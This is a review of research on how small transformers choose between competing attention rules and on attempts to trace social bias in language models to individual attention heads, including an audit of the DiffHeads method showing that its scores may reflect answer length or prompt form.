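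### Two rules that always agree

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, describe a plateau during which models appear to use a positional shortcut. They mainly asked what models learn afterwards if two rules both give the right answer on every training document.

Each of their documents contains 45 to 55 short statements, followed by a query. A statement could be, for example, "door, colour, red" and the query "door, colour?", though the real tokens are arbitrary identifiers. The old value of the queried fact appears several times, and then a new value, which is the right answer, appears once. A few statements about other things come between this update and the query.

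In these documents, the new value is both the most recent and the rarest, so a model could use either recency or rarity and get the same accuracy. To separate the two rules, Liao and Liang edited test documents, keeping the first copy of the old value and changing the rest to the new value.

| | Values stated for the door's colour, in order | Most recent | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original document | red, red, red, blue | blue | blue |
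| Edited document | red, blue, blue, blue | blue | red |

They then measured how the edit changed the logit difference, "red" minus "blue". The difference should rise if the model favours rare values, fall if repetition makes the model more confident in a value, and stay the same if the model goes only by recency. As a control, they made the same kind of edit to a fact that the query didn't ask about. The median change stayed within 0.015 of zero.

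The experiment had 25 settings, each combining 3, 5, 8, 12 or 16 copies of the old value with one of five ranges of distance between the update and the query. Three models were trained for each setting, with different seeds. All 75 models had 8 layers and about 26 million parameters.

### The ceiling of the positional shortcut

Before a model learns to look up the queried fact, it can guess by copying the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. The best possible accuracy of this shortcut follows from the layout:

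1. Each statement has four tokens: an entity, an attribute, a value and a separator. The query also has four.
2. Suppose *k* statements come between the update and the query. The new value is then followed by its own separator, 4*k* tokens of other statements, and the four tokens of the query.
3. Counting back from the end, the new value is therefore token number 4*k* + 6, however long the document is. For *k* = 1, 2 and 3, this is the 10th, 14th and 18th token from the end.
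4. A model that always copies the 14th token from the end is right only when *k* = 2. If *k* is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, this happens a third of the time.

The ceiling is one divided by the number of possible distances, so it was 1/3 for the narrowest ranges and 1/17 for the widest. Varying the distance therefore weakens the positional shortcut, much as varying the filler length does in the copying task.

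Liao and Liang compared this ceiling with the accuracy of five models before they had learned to look up facts.

| Copies of the old value | Statements between update and query | Ceiling | Accuracy | Share of the ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 33.3% | 32.6% | 98% |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 33.3% | 32.5% | 98% |
| 3 | 2 to 8 | 14.3% | 10.5% | 73% |
| 2 | 4 to 12 | 11.1% | 7.7% | 70% |
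| 2 | 2 to 8 | 14.3% | 0.2% | 1% |

The match is very close only for the narrow ranges, and the table has no model with the widest range. Four of the five models also come from settings with only two copies of the old value. The main results exclude those settings because four of the five models trained on them hadn't learned to look up facts after 12,000 steps.

A second test supports the view that these models weren't looking anything up. When a document repeats a statement, a model that can match facts should predict the repeated value. The models in the table did so at most 4.6% of the time. If this account is right, some attention head must do the copying, because only attention moves information between positions in a transformer. Liao and Liang didn't inspect the heads or determine which position each model copied from.

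Models left this early phase much sooner when documents repeated the old value more often. With three copies, the step at which the loss fell most steeply averaged between about 4,200 and 6,100, depending on the seed. With 12 or 16 copies, it was about 400, and models that learned this fast never fully adopted the shortcut. This is probably because the training loss covers every token in the document, so each repeated statement also trains the model to look up a fact.

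### Same data, different rules

All 75 models had a final accuracy of at least 99.9%. For each model, Liao and Liang reported the share of edited documents on which the logit difference moved towards the old value, as it would in a model that favours rare values. In 13 of the 25 settings, this share differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. With three copies of the old value and 4 to 12 statements between update and query, the shares for the three seeds were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. The choice of test documents can't explain such gaps, since it contributes a standard error of at most 0.025. Random hardware effects can't explain them either, since repeating a run with the same seed reproduced its training loss exactly.

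These shares count only the direction of each change, so they exaggerate how opposed the models are. In the model that scored 0.098, the median change in the logit difference was −0.024, which multiplies the odds of the old value by 0.98. In the model that scored 0.977, the median was 0.87 for documents with few surviving copies of the old value and 1.49 for those with more, which multiplies the odds by 2.4 and 4.4. Across all 75 models, no median was below −0.12, while some were above 5. Some models therefore almost ignore how often a value occurs, as a recency rule requires, while others also favour rare values.

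The table shows how the results depend on the number of copies. For each seed, the second column gives the average over the five distance ranges.

| Copies of the old value | Step at which the loss fell most steeply | Average share | Settings that differed by more than 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,500 / 6,100 / 4,220 | 0.48 | 4 of 5 |
| 5 | 1,740 / 2,660 / 1,960 | 0.77 | 3 of 5 |
| 8 | 740 / 1,180 / 820 | 0.86 | 2 of 5 |
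| 12 | about 400 | 0.96 | 1 of 5 |
| 16 | about 400 | 0.88 | 3 of 5 |

Liao and Liang conclude that the data determine when a mechanism appears but not which mechanism appears, because two rules that agree on every training document always have the same loss.

The result also depends on when the model is tested. In 32 of the 75 runs, the share was below 0.20 shortly before the model learned to look up facts. Someone who tested it then would conclude that repetition strengthens a value, although the model couldn't yet look up facts. Waiting until it can isn't always enough. One model could look up facts by step 5,000, but its share was still 0.34 at step 10,000 and then jumped to 0.86 by step 12,000. Its accuracy was 100% the whole time.

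### How far does this conclusion reach?

The data alone don't determine the timing. With three copies and the widest range of distances, the loss fell most steeply at step 3,400 with one seed and at step 9,600 with another. The timing also depends on the architecture. In one setting, Liao and Liang halved the starting value of a parameter that scales the attention scores, and neither of the two models they trained this way learned to look up facts within 16,000 steps. With the original value, both had learned to do so by step 5,000.

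The data also have some influence on which rule a model learns. The average share rises from 0.48 with three copies to 0.96 with twelve. In four of the five settings with twelve copies, all three models scored at least 0.95. Two rules can have the same final loss and still not be equally likely to be learned, because one may be easier to reach. The induction head and the positional shortcut in the copying task are an example.

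It is less clear what happens when the rules sometimes disagree in training, because recency and rarity agreed in all 25 settings. Liao and Liang acknowledge that they have no comparison without this agreement. Their closest evidence concerns the positional shortcut, which is wrong on at least two-thirds of the training documents. All 75 models abandoned it, as one would expect if the loss favours the right rule clearly enough, but three of the five models trained with two copies were still using it after 12,000 steps. Other experiments better show how much chance matters when the loss distinguishes the right rule from the wrong one.

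### Chance in learning sparse attention patterns

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on a task with a single right answer. The input is 16 random bits. Each of the 16 output bits indicates whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd, and the model has to learn which three.

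The loss fell in sudden steps, and at each step the model learned one output bit. In the step the researchers examined closely, two heads went from attending nearly uniformly to attending to the right inputs. Models with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times. When the researchers, following Gopalani and Hu, added a bonus to the attention scores of the right inputs, the model learned the task almost at once.

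This task shows especially well why a partly right attention pattern may not help. If a model finds two of the three bits, the third is equally likely to make the sum odd or even, so the model predicts no better than chance. The number of possible patterns also grows quickly with input length. With 32 input bits, models almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one input bit or on all of them.

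Baherwani and colleagues found similar variation in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated string of digits. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but at different points in training. Some smaller models never did. For models that succeeded, the researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that answered correctly and patched them into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the difference in performance between the two. They chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the result shows that better attention patterns are enough to produce the skill, but not that these heads are necessary.

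In these experiments, chance affected when a model learned the right pattern, and sometimes whether it did so within the available time. The loss clearly favoured the right pattern here, so chance can matter even when the competing rules don't always agree. A model that fails a task after a fixed amount of training therefore hasn't necessarily settled on a shortcut, and may just not have found the right pattern yet.

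Random differences in pretraining can also affect how well a model generalises after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combined seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds each and found that the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalised. Differences in pretraining loss can't explain this, because generalisation still varied between 266 seeds when fine-tuning began from models with nearly the same loss. Neither the starting weights nor the order of the data predicted the result alone, so their combination mattered. These results concern performance, not attention, but they show that models with similar pretraining loss can learn different things from the same fine-tuning data.

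### A key that attracts attention from everywhere

In *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026), the shortcut works on only about half of the training examples, but models often don't learn to solve the rest. Each example is a sequence of vectors. The first part of each vector is random, and the second contains one of several possible answers. At one location, the first part comes from a different distribution, and the model has to find that location and report its answer. In about half of the examples, the first part at that location is also close to a vector that is the same in every example, so a model can get those examples right by searching for that vector.

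The researchers trained transformers with one layer and one head, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They sorted the models into three groups. Correct models scored above 90% in both training and testing. Biased models scored 50% to 80% in training but only about 20% to 40% in testing. Degenerate models did no better than chance.

In many of the models that failed, the key for the fixed vector kept growing longer. This matters because an attention score is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. For a query of length 2, a key of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 1.8, while a key of length 4 with a cosine of only 0.3 scores 2.4. Softmax then gives the second key 65% of the attention, although its direction matches the query much less well. A long key has this advantage with every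 query that points even slightly in its direction, so one token can draw attention from all over a sequence.

The process also reinforces itself, because long keys produce larger updates to the queries, and longer queries produce larger updates to the keys. Tokens that receive little attention contribute little to the updates, so the model has trouble learning that they are useful.

Govindarajan and colleagues propose scaling every key to length 1. In the example, this changes the scores to 1.8 and 0.6, so the better match gets 77% of the attention. Queries can still have any length, so each position can control how sharply it focuses. With this change, 58% of the models found the correct solution, more than with standard attention. When both queries and keys were scaled, almost none did, apparently because this removed information that the model needed to recognise the unusual location.

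The toy task supports the idea that growing keys can lock in a shortcut, but it doesn't test whether one token draws attention from every position. The model makes its prediction from a single special token in a single layer, so only that token's query matters. The change also matters much less in ordinary language modelling, where it lowered the perplexity of a 90-million-parameter model on a set of Wikipedia articles from 28.9 to 28.5.

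The toy task is an important test of Liao and Liang's conclusion in the opposite case, where the shortcut fails on half of the training data. The correct rule therefore has a much lower loss, but whether the model learns it still depends on the starting weights and the training settings. A model may end up with a shortcut because it learns the shortcut first and further training does not easily dislodge it, even if the data contain plenty of evidence against it.

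### Sporadic errors in a one-bit memory

Three years before this work, the group that had studied shallow solutions to automata found unpredictable attention errors in a very simple task. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023), the model has to remember a single bit. Each sequence alternates between instructions and bits. "Write" means to store the next bit, "ignore" means the next bit doesn't matter, and "read" means the next bit must be the one written most recently. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the right answer is 0.

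In the training data, 80% of the instructions were "ignore" and the rest were divided equally between "write" and "read". Liu and colleagues tested the models on sparse sequences, with 98% "ignore", and on dense sequences, with 10%. Both kinds can occur in training but are rare. For example, in a long enough sequence, the chance that a model has to look back more than 50 instructions to find the last "write" is about 0.5% in training and about 61% in the sparse test.

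Transformers appeared to learn the task perfectly on ordinary sequences but made occasional errors on both sparse and dense ones. These errors are known as attention glitches. The error rate varied a lot between random seeds, and even between checkpoints of the same model. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no errors in any of 100 runs, with a twentieth of the training data.

A transformer can represent the right method, so its errors need another explanation. One of two possible explanations that Liu and colleagues discuss is that attention becomes diluted in long sequences. If the right token's score is 5 points above all the others, it gets 60% of the attention when there are 100 other tokens but only 23% when there are 500.

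The other problem is that a head must combine content with position to find the latest "write". Suppose a head adds 10 points to the score of every written bit and subtracts 0.1 points for each token of distance. If one write directly follows another, their bits are two tokens apart and their scores differ by only 0.2, so the older one gets 45% of their combined attention. Subtracting 2 points per token instead reduces the older one's share to less than 2%. But an ignored bit then outscores any written bit more than five tokens further back, so a setting that works when writes are frequent can fail when they are rare.

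The researchers trained 10,625 transformers in search of a remedy. Larger models and more training data of the usual kind helped somewhat, but sometimes improved results on sparse sequences at the expense of dense ones, or vice versa. A penalty that encouraged sharper attention cut errors by about a factor of ten, though some heads still attended sharply to the wrong "write". The best remedy by far was to train on a mixture that included many sparse and dense sequences. With this mixture, 6 of 25 models made no errors in testing.

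These errors resemble shortcuts in that they appear when the data change, but Liu and colleagues didn't identify a cue that the faulty heads rely on. The study does help show what happens when rules disagree only rarely. Because every valid sequence can occur in training, a faulty method has a higher loss than the right one, but only by a tiny amount. The results then vary between seeds, much as they do when two rules never disagree. Making the disagreements common greatly reduced errors, so the data can have more influence on which method a model learns if they contain enough examples where the methods give different answers.

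Liu and colleagues suggested that attention glitches might cause some of the reasoning errors of large language models, but didn't test this directly. Later work has concentrated on why the flip-flop task is hard and on changes to the architecture. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) proves that attention with fixed numerical precision is no more powerful, in a certain formal sense, than attention that always picks the leftmost of several equally good matches, while the task requires the rightmost. This is consistent with the finding that a transformer can represent the right method, because a model may use position encodings and higher precision to break ties for sequences up to a given length. *PaTH Attention* (2025) introduces a position encoding and proves that a two-layer transformer using it can solve the task almost perfectly if the transformer's precision grows slowly with sequence length.

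That proof concerns what a model can represent, but training has since produced a full solution too. *TRA* (2025) presents a form of attention that combines position and content more effectively, and reports 100% accuracy on the flip-flop task with every seed tested. According to the paper, this is the first transformer to solve the task completely, although two earlier designs, FoT and CoPE, come very close.

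## Social bias traced to single attention heads

Researchers who design the training data for a small transformer know which answer is right and which tokens a head should attend to. They know neither for a pretrained language model that repeats social stereotypes. Several groups have still tried to trace such stereotypes to single attention heads, and most then removed those heads to make the model fairer. A bias head is one that their methods rank high as a source of social bias, but it may not attend to a social group or cause the bias.

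### When a stereotype is an attention shortcut

In the prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", "she" could be the nurse, with a continuation such as "was caring", or the farmer, with one such as "was screaming". The text doesn't show which of the two is a woman, but a model may connect "she" to the nurse because most nurses in its training data are women. If a head at "she" makes this connection by attending to "nurse", and the continuation depends on it, the head meets all four conditions for an attention shortcut. In general, a stereotype is an attention shortcut when a head attends to a word for a group and the model uses that word to predict a trait that the text doesn't support.

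As before, this assumes a narrower task than continuing documents, which here is to work out from the text whom the pronoun refers to.

Other biases don't fit this description. A model that prefers "he" to "she" in every sentence is biased, but it isn't using a cue in the text. A model that answers "Who is more trustworthy, men or women?" when it should decline may tend to pick one of the options it is given. Several of the measures below would count all these cases as the same thing.

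### Scoring, ranking and removing heads

Most studies of bias heads follow the same steps:

1. Choose a set of texts and a measure of bias.
2. Give every head a score for its contribution to the bias.
3. Rank the heads and select those at the top.
4. Ablate the selected heads.
5. Measure the bias again, along with some measure of general performance.

The studies differ mainly in how they score each head. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) based their score on patching and didn't ablate any heads. For prompts like the one about the nurse, they divided the probability of the continuation that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. They then changed "she" to "he" and measured how much this ratio changed. To find one head's share of the change, they kept "she" in the text but gave the head the attention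 weights it had with "he".

Suppose replacing "she" with "he" raises the ratio from 0.50 to 0.60, an increase of 20%. If copying one head's attention weights raises it from 0.50 to 0.55, that head has an indirect effect of 10%. The rest of the change may go through other heads or bypass attention. For example, "he" may make "was caring" less likely regardless of which occupations the sentence mentions.

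In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. The six most useful heads were in layers 4 and 5. Vig and colleagues also plotted where the strongest heads attend, and found that head 10 in layer 5 attended to the person who fits the stereotype, the nurse for "she" and the farmer for "he".

This is the clearest example of a stereotype working as an attention shortcut. The researchers patched only the attention weights, so their result shows that where the head attends affects the prediction. Earlier work linked the same head to finding what a pronoun refers to, so removing the head might also damage an ability the model needs.

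The effect is modest, though. The main results exclude examples in which the swap had the opposite effect, as well as the weakest quarter of the rest. In the remaining examples, the swap changed the ratio in GPT-2 small by 25% on average, compared with 7% in a copy with random weights. Without the exclusions, the average change in GPT-2 small was 11.5%. In BERT, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one way of scoring the continuations but not under another.

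Vig and colleagues also found stereotypes present before these heads act. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. For such prompts, the most influential neurons were mostly in the word vectors and the first layer. Removing a head in the middle of the model could block one route from "nurse" to the prediction, but would leave the association in place.

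### Gradients and leave-one-out scores

Patching every head takes many runs of the model. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, got a score for every head from a single forward and backward pass. They multiplied each head's output by a number *m*<sub>h</sub>, which is 1 in normal use and 0 if the head is removed. The head's bias score is the gradient

*b*<sub>h</sub> = ∂|SEAT| / ∂*m*<sub>h</sub>.

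The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) compares word vectors. For instance, it measures whether the vector for "emotional" is closer to those for feminine words than to those for masculine words, and whether words with the opposite stereotype show the reverse. A positive *b*<sub>h</sub> means that weakening the head slightly would reduce the association. Setting the head to zero is a much larger change, so the gradient only estimates the effect of removing it.

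Yang and colleagues checked whether the heads with positive scores treat groups differently. They took sentences from a Reddit forum that contained a stereotype, such as "women are emotional", and swapped the group word. In one BERT head, the rescaled attention between "emotional" and the group word was 0.0167 for "women" and 0.0073 for "men". Over 500 sentences, heads with positive scores gave significantly more attention to the group word in the original sentences than in the swapped ones. The other heads showed no significant difference. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2, and for racial stereotypes in BERT.

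This is useful evidence for the first condition for an attention shortcut, because the test changes only the group word and uses different text from the scoring. Masking a few top heads lowered the bias score, and removing heads with strongly negative scores raised it. This is weaker evidence for the fourth condition, because SEAT measures distances between vectors rather than what a model writes.

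In *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) measured bias in generated text. They gave models prompts that differed in the group they mentioned and used a classifier to rate the toxicity of each continuation. They then added up how far each group's toxicity was from the average. If continuations score 0.6 for one group and 0.8 for another, the average is 0.7 and the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

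A head's score is the model's bias with the head in place minus its bias without it. Zayed and colleagues also measured how much removing each head hurt the model's predictions of Wikipedia text. They kept the heads whose removal hurt predictions most (the top 30% in five of the six models) and pruned the heads with the highest bias scores from the rest. The reduction in gender bias ranged from 8% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 39.5% in the smaller of two GPT-Neo models, with only a slight loss in prediction quality.

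The protection was necessary. Pruning by the bias score alone usually reduced bias further but often made the models' predictions unacceptably bad, and pruning heads at random often ruined them.

Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that scoring heads one at a time has a weakness, because the effects of removing several heads don't simply add up. Two heads that do the same work may both score near zero, even if removing them together would eliminate the bias.

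The heads the study found were also not specific to one stereotype. In GPT-2, one head was among the most influential 20% for all five kinds of bias tested, including gender, race and nationality. This head might respond to group words in general, or it might affect the text's toxicity in some other way. The study didn't look at what the heads attend to, so it can't show whether any of them is an attention shortcut.

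### Heads that rank high for unfair answers

*Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffHeads, a method for finding heads that are active when a model gives an unfair answer. The researchers asked eight models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. They asked each question in two ways, telling the model either to answer directly or to think step by step. On average across the models, 51.8% of the direct answers were unfair, compared with 9.4% of the step-by-step answers.

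Another language model judged each answer. It counted an answer as fair if the model declined to choose or gave a fair explanation, and as unfair if the model picked one of the groups. The researchers then scored each head by how strongly its output pointed in the direction of the answer:

*S*<sub>h</sub> = average over the answer's tokens of max(0, *o*<sub>h</sub> · *v*)²,

where *o*<sub>h</sub> is what the head adds to the residual stream at a token and *v* is a vector that represents the first few tokens of the answer. DiffHeads masks heads that rank high for unfair answers but not for fair ones.

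With direct questions, this lowered the share of unfair answers from 57.9% to 28.5% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 31.7% to 10.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Masking random heads instead raised the share to 68.1% in Llama and lowered it slightly, to 27.7%, in Qwen.

Scores for writing code barely changed, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 4.2 points in Llama and 1.8 in Qwen. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by 6.7 points in Llama, from 58.8%, and by 2.3 points in Qwen. Han and colleagues describe the loss in performance as minimal, but Llama's 6.7-point drop seems too large for that description.

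An earlier experiment in the same study also fits poorly with the conclusion. The researchers masked suspected bias heads in the last layer of Qwen and recorded only the absolute size of the change in unfairness. They describe the changes as increases of up to 18 points for direct answers and 60 for step-by-step ones. If that is right, masking these heads made the answers less fair.

The main results are more favourable, but the judge's rule limits what can be concluded from them. A head that helps the model give any definite answer would rank high for unfair answers, even if it had no connection with social groups.

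### Information that a model may not use

A different approach is to look for heads that contain information about stereotypes. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) did this for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B by training a probe, a small separate network, to tell stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences using the outputs of the model's heads. The probe was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. D'Souza then estimated how much each head contributed to the probe's accuracy. Without the top 20% or so of heads, the probe did no better than chance.

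D'Souza set the most important neurons within the top heads to zero, but this barely reduced the models' preference for stereotypes. GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence than to the alternative in 55.97% of cases before the change and 55.85% after it. In Llama, the figure fell from 58.22% to 57.68%. A model with no preference would score 50%.

D'Souza's explanation is that the same information also reaches the output by other routes. A probe trained only on GPT-2's word vectors, before any head had processed them, was right 73.4% of the time, about as often as the probe trained on the heads. Both probes may have relied partly on the individual words. In one pair from the dataset, the stereotype is that a Hispanic person is "dirty" and the alternative is "clean". If stereotypes more often use unpleasant words, a probe could do fairly well without connecting the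 trait to the group. A probe can therefore identify heads that contain information about stereotypes without showing that the model uses those heads to produce stereotypes.

### Removing part of a head

Ablating a whole head also removes any useful functions it has. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, tried to remove only the part related to gender. The method, ROBIN, uses sentences from WinoBias, the dataset that supplied Vig and colleagues' nurse and farmer examples. It pairs each sentence with a copy that has "he" and "she" swapped.

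ROBIN ranks heads by how sensitive the model's prediction of the pronoun is to their attention weights. For each selected head, it finds the four directions in which the head's output changes most when the pronoun changes, and removes the part of the output that lies along them. In GPT-2, a head's output has 64 dimensions, so 60 remain.

The table compares this with setting whole heads to zero, for 20 heads per model. The gap is the average difference between the two pronouns' probabilities, in percentage points. For the two BERT models, the perplexity columns give a close equivalent of perplexity.

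| Model | Gap, original | Gap, whole heads zeroed | Gap, four directions removed | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, whole heads zeroed | Perplexity, four directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |

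Removing four directions closed the gap about as well in three of the models and did much less damage in all four. The two methods' rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads, so the difference comes mostly from what Jahan did to the heads rather than which ones Jahan chose.

It is less clear that these heads are a source of stereotypes. The ranking doesn't compare the two versions of a sentence, so any head that matters for predicting pronouns can score high. Similarly, a model that preferred "he" for every occupation would have a large gap even without stereotypes about nurses or farmers.

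Jahan also used the same dataset to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the result. The intervention removes what changes most when the pronoun changes, so one would expect it to shrink a gap between pronouns. Results were inconsistent on StereoSet, a separate test of stereotypes about gender, race, profession and religion. The overall preference for stereotypes rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points in BERT, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2. Jahan acknowledges the reuse of data, presents the work as a pilot study and doesn't claim to have found the cause of the bias.

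### An audit of DiffHeads

In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) tested whether the DiffHeads score measures bias. Alam used the same two models as Han and colleagues, asked 60 questions in both styles to select the heads, and kept 80 other questions for testing. The prompts gave the model a persona that encouraged it to choose.

A set of rules, rather than a language model, labelled each answer unfair if it picked a group, fair if it declined or hedged, and unclassifiable otherwise. These labels matched Alam's own blind labels on 87% of 120 sampled answers.

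The audit also found the difference between the two styles. In Qwen, 80% of direct answers were unfair, compared with 22.5% of step-by-step answers. In Llama, the figures were 77.8% and 16.7%. These results support the observation behind DiffHeads, and the audit's criticism concerns the explanation in terms of heads.

Alam first looked for a simpler property that could produce the same ranking. Answers that pick a group are usually shorter than answers that decline to, which usually explain why. Alam regrouped the scores from the same answers into long and short, ignoring fairness. Across all heads, the correlation between the two sets of results was −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, meaning that heads that scored higher for unfair answers tended to score lower for long ones. In Qwen, nine of the top ten bias heads were also among the ten most strongly associated with short answers.

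Several checks also pointed to length. For example, the correlation hardly changed when Alam scored only the first 12 tokens of every answer. But all these checks used answers in which length and fairness were correlated, so none could separate the two.

### Testing length directly

To separate length from fairness, Alam asked Qwen the same 60 questions with two additional prompts. One told the model to state its choice and then explain it in detail, and the other told it to answer in one short sentence. These prompts produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, which had been rare. Alam kept the ten selected heads fixed and measured how their score varied with length and with fairness.

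When Alam pooled the answers to all four prompts, the score still had a strong negative correlation with length (−0.758), but the results within each prompt were different.

| Prompt | Labelled answers | Correlation of score with length | Correlation of score with unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 60 | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Think step by step | 40 | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Explain in detail | 60 | −0.277 | 0.387 |
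| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | 0.725 |

The score's correlation with length was strongly negative for one prompt, positive for another and almost zero for the one-sentence prompt, where length explained 1% of the variation in the score. If the heads tracked length, the correlation should have the same sign for every prompt.

The one-sentence result shows that something other than length can change the score. By itself, it doesn't justify Alam's description of it as decisive, because the answers averaged only ten tokens and differed so little in length that length could hardly have explained any difference in score.

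Comparing the prompts gives better evidence. The one-sentence prompt, with answers of about 10 tokens, and the step-by-step prompt, with answers of about 384 tokens, both had a positive effect on the score. The prompt for detailed explanations, with answers of about 165 tokens, had a negative effect. If the score simply fell with length, the detailed answers would have scored between the other two.

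The prompt explained 64% of the variation in the score, compared with 52% for length and unfairness together. The four prompts differed in wording, position of the instruction and required form of answer, and the experiment can't show which of these differences matters.

In the last column of the table, the score was higher for unfair answers under every prompt. This difference could reflect bias, which would support DiffHeads, or only the presence of a word like "men" in the answer. Under the labelling rules, an answer must name a group to count as unfair, whereas short refusals usually don't name one and say, for instance, that a trait is "not determined by gender". Among the one-sentence answers, the unfairness label and the presence of a group's name agreed in 59 of 60 cases.

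The second possibility is easy to imagine because the formula compares a head's output with a vector made from the answer's first tokens. If a direct answer begins with "Men", a head that helps produce that word may score high whether it got the word from a stereotype or copied it from the question.

### Removing the heads again

The selected heads might still cause unfair answers, whatever the score measures. Alam tested this by masking them and asking the models the 80 test questions. The original description doesn't specify some details, including how many heads to select and whether the answer vector should come from the model's last layer or the head's own layer. Alam selected ten heads per model and tried both versions of the answer vector. Before masking, 76.2% of Qwen's classifiable answers and 70.8% of Llama's were unfair.

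| Model | Source of the answer vector | Change in share of unfair answers (points) | Unclassifiable answers, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Last layer | +1.3 | 0 |
| Qwen | Same layer | +11.1 | 1 |
| Llama | Same layer | +8.6 | 7 |
| Llama | Last layer | −12.7 | 25 |

Only one version lowered the share of unfair answers, and 31% of its answers were unclassifiable. Alam left out those 25 answers and found that 32 of the remaining 55 were unfair, which is 58.2%, a fall of 12.7 points. Counting the unclassifiable answers as fair would have lowered the share to 40% and made a damaged model look much fairer. Even with them left out, the fall is unreliable, because the answers that broke down might have been mostly unfair, which would lower the share among the rest. Alam therefore excluded this result.

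The other three changes went in the wrong direction. The largest was statistically significant, with eight answers changing from fair to unfair and none from unfair to fair.

Alam also masked ten random sets of heads in each model, drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. After excluding sets that produced too many unclassifiable answers, Alam found that the share of unfair answers ranged from 64.1% to 100% in Qwen and from 60.3% to 88.6% in Llama. Studies in this field usually compare against a single random set, so the choice of set could make almost any result look good or bad.

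Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than masking. On 61 questions, Qwen gave unfair answers 96.7% of the time with the persona, 18.0% without it, and 27.9% with an explicit instruction to be fair. Similarly, an instruction to avoid stereotypes accounted for most of the improvement in BiasGym.

### How much of the original result survives?

The audit doesn't completely refute DiffHeads. Alam selected heads using 60 questions, while Han and colleagues had 2,516. Alam also ran the models with weights compressed to 4 bits and didn't test whether compression changes the scores. Finally, Alam had to guess the missing details, so the original code may select different heads.

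The small number of questions probably didn't make the ranking unreliable, because scores from two halves of the data agreed closely. Eighty test questions are also enough to detect an effect as large as the one Han and colleagues reported, since halving the share of unfair answers in Qwen would have changed about 30 answers. A positive control also showed that the procedure could detect the effect of masking heads. The uncertainty about which heads to select is harder to dismiss, because the two versions shared only two of their ten heads in Qwen.

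Random variation alone probably doesn't explain the original result either. Han and colleagues reported falls of 29 points in Llama and 21 in Qwen, while none of Alam's usable random sets lowered the share by more than about 12 points. But Han and colleagues didn't report how many answers were incoherent after masking, or whether the answers became longer or vaguer, so readers can't tell whether the heads carried stereotypes or whether masking them made the model less likely to give a clear answer.

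The objection about length applies only to methods that compare generated answers with different labels. Yang et al. and Jahan used pairs of sentences that are identical except for the group word or pronoun, so answer length can't affect their scores. Alam replies that such pairs have a similar problem, because a head may respond to the group word or pronoun itself, even if no stereotype is involved.

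This reply is stronger against Jahan, who measures the probability of the pronoun itself, than against Vig and colleagues, whom Alam doesn't discuss. Vig and colleagues changed the pronoun and measured the effect on whether the text continues with caring or screaming. If a head only registered the pronoun's gender, without connecting it to the nurse or the farmer, we would not expect changing the pronoun to shift the head's attention to a different person.

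### Checks for future studies

Alam recommends several checks for anyone who claims to have found bias heads. The table shows how close the earlier studies come to meeting them.

| Recommended check | Earlier studies |
|---|---|
| Recompute the scores with the same answers grouped by another property, such as length | None did this. |
| Compare the selected heads with at least ten random sets from the same layers, and report the whole range | Zayed and colleagues and Han and colleagues tested random heads but didn't report such a range. Jahan didn't test random heads. |
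| Count broken answers on the bias test itself, and state how they enter the result | None did this. Zayed and colleagues and Jahan measured text prediction on Wikipedia articles, and Han and colleagues used unrelated tasks. |
| If another property might explain the scores, vary it in an experiment | Vig and colleagues and Yang and colleagues changed one word and kept the rest of the text the same. None of the studies that judged generated answers varied their length or form. |

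The last check corrected Alam's own conclusion. Before the experiment with four prompts, Alam had predicted that the heads would track length and that the unfairness label would add nothing once length was accounted for. The correlations supported this mistaken prediction, and more correlations of the same kind would only have made it look more certain.

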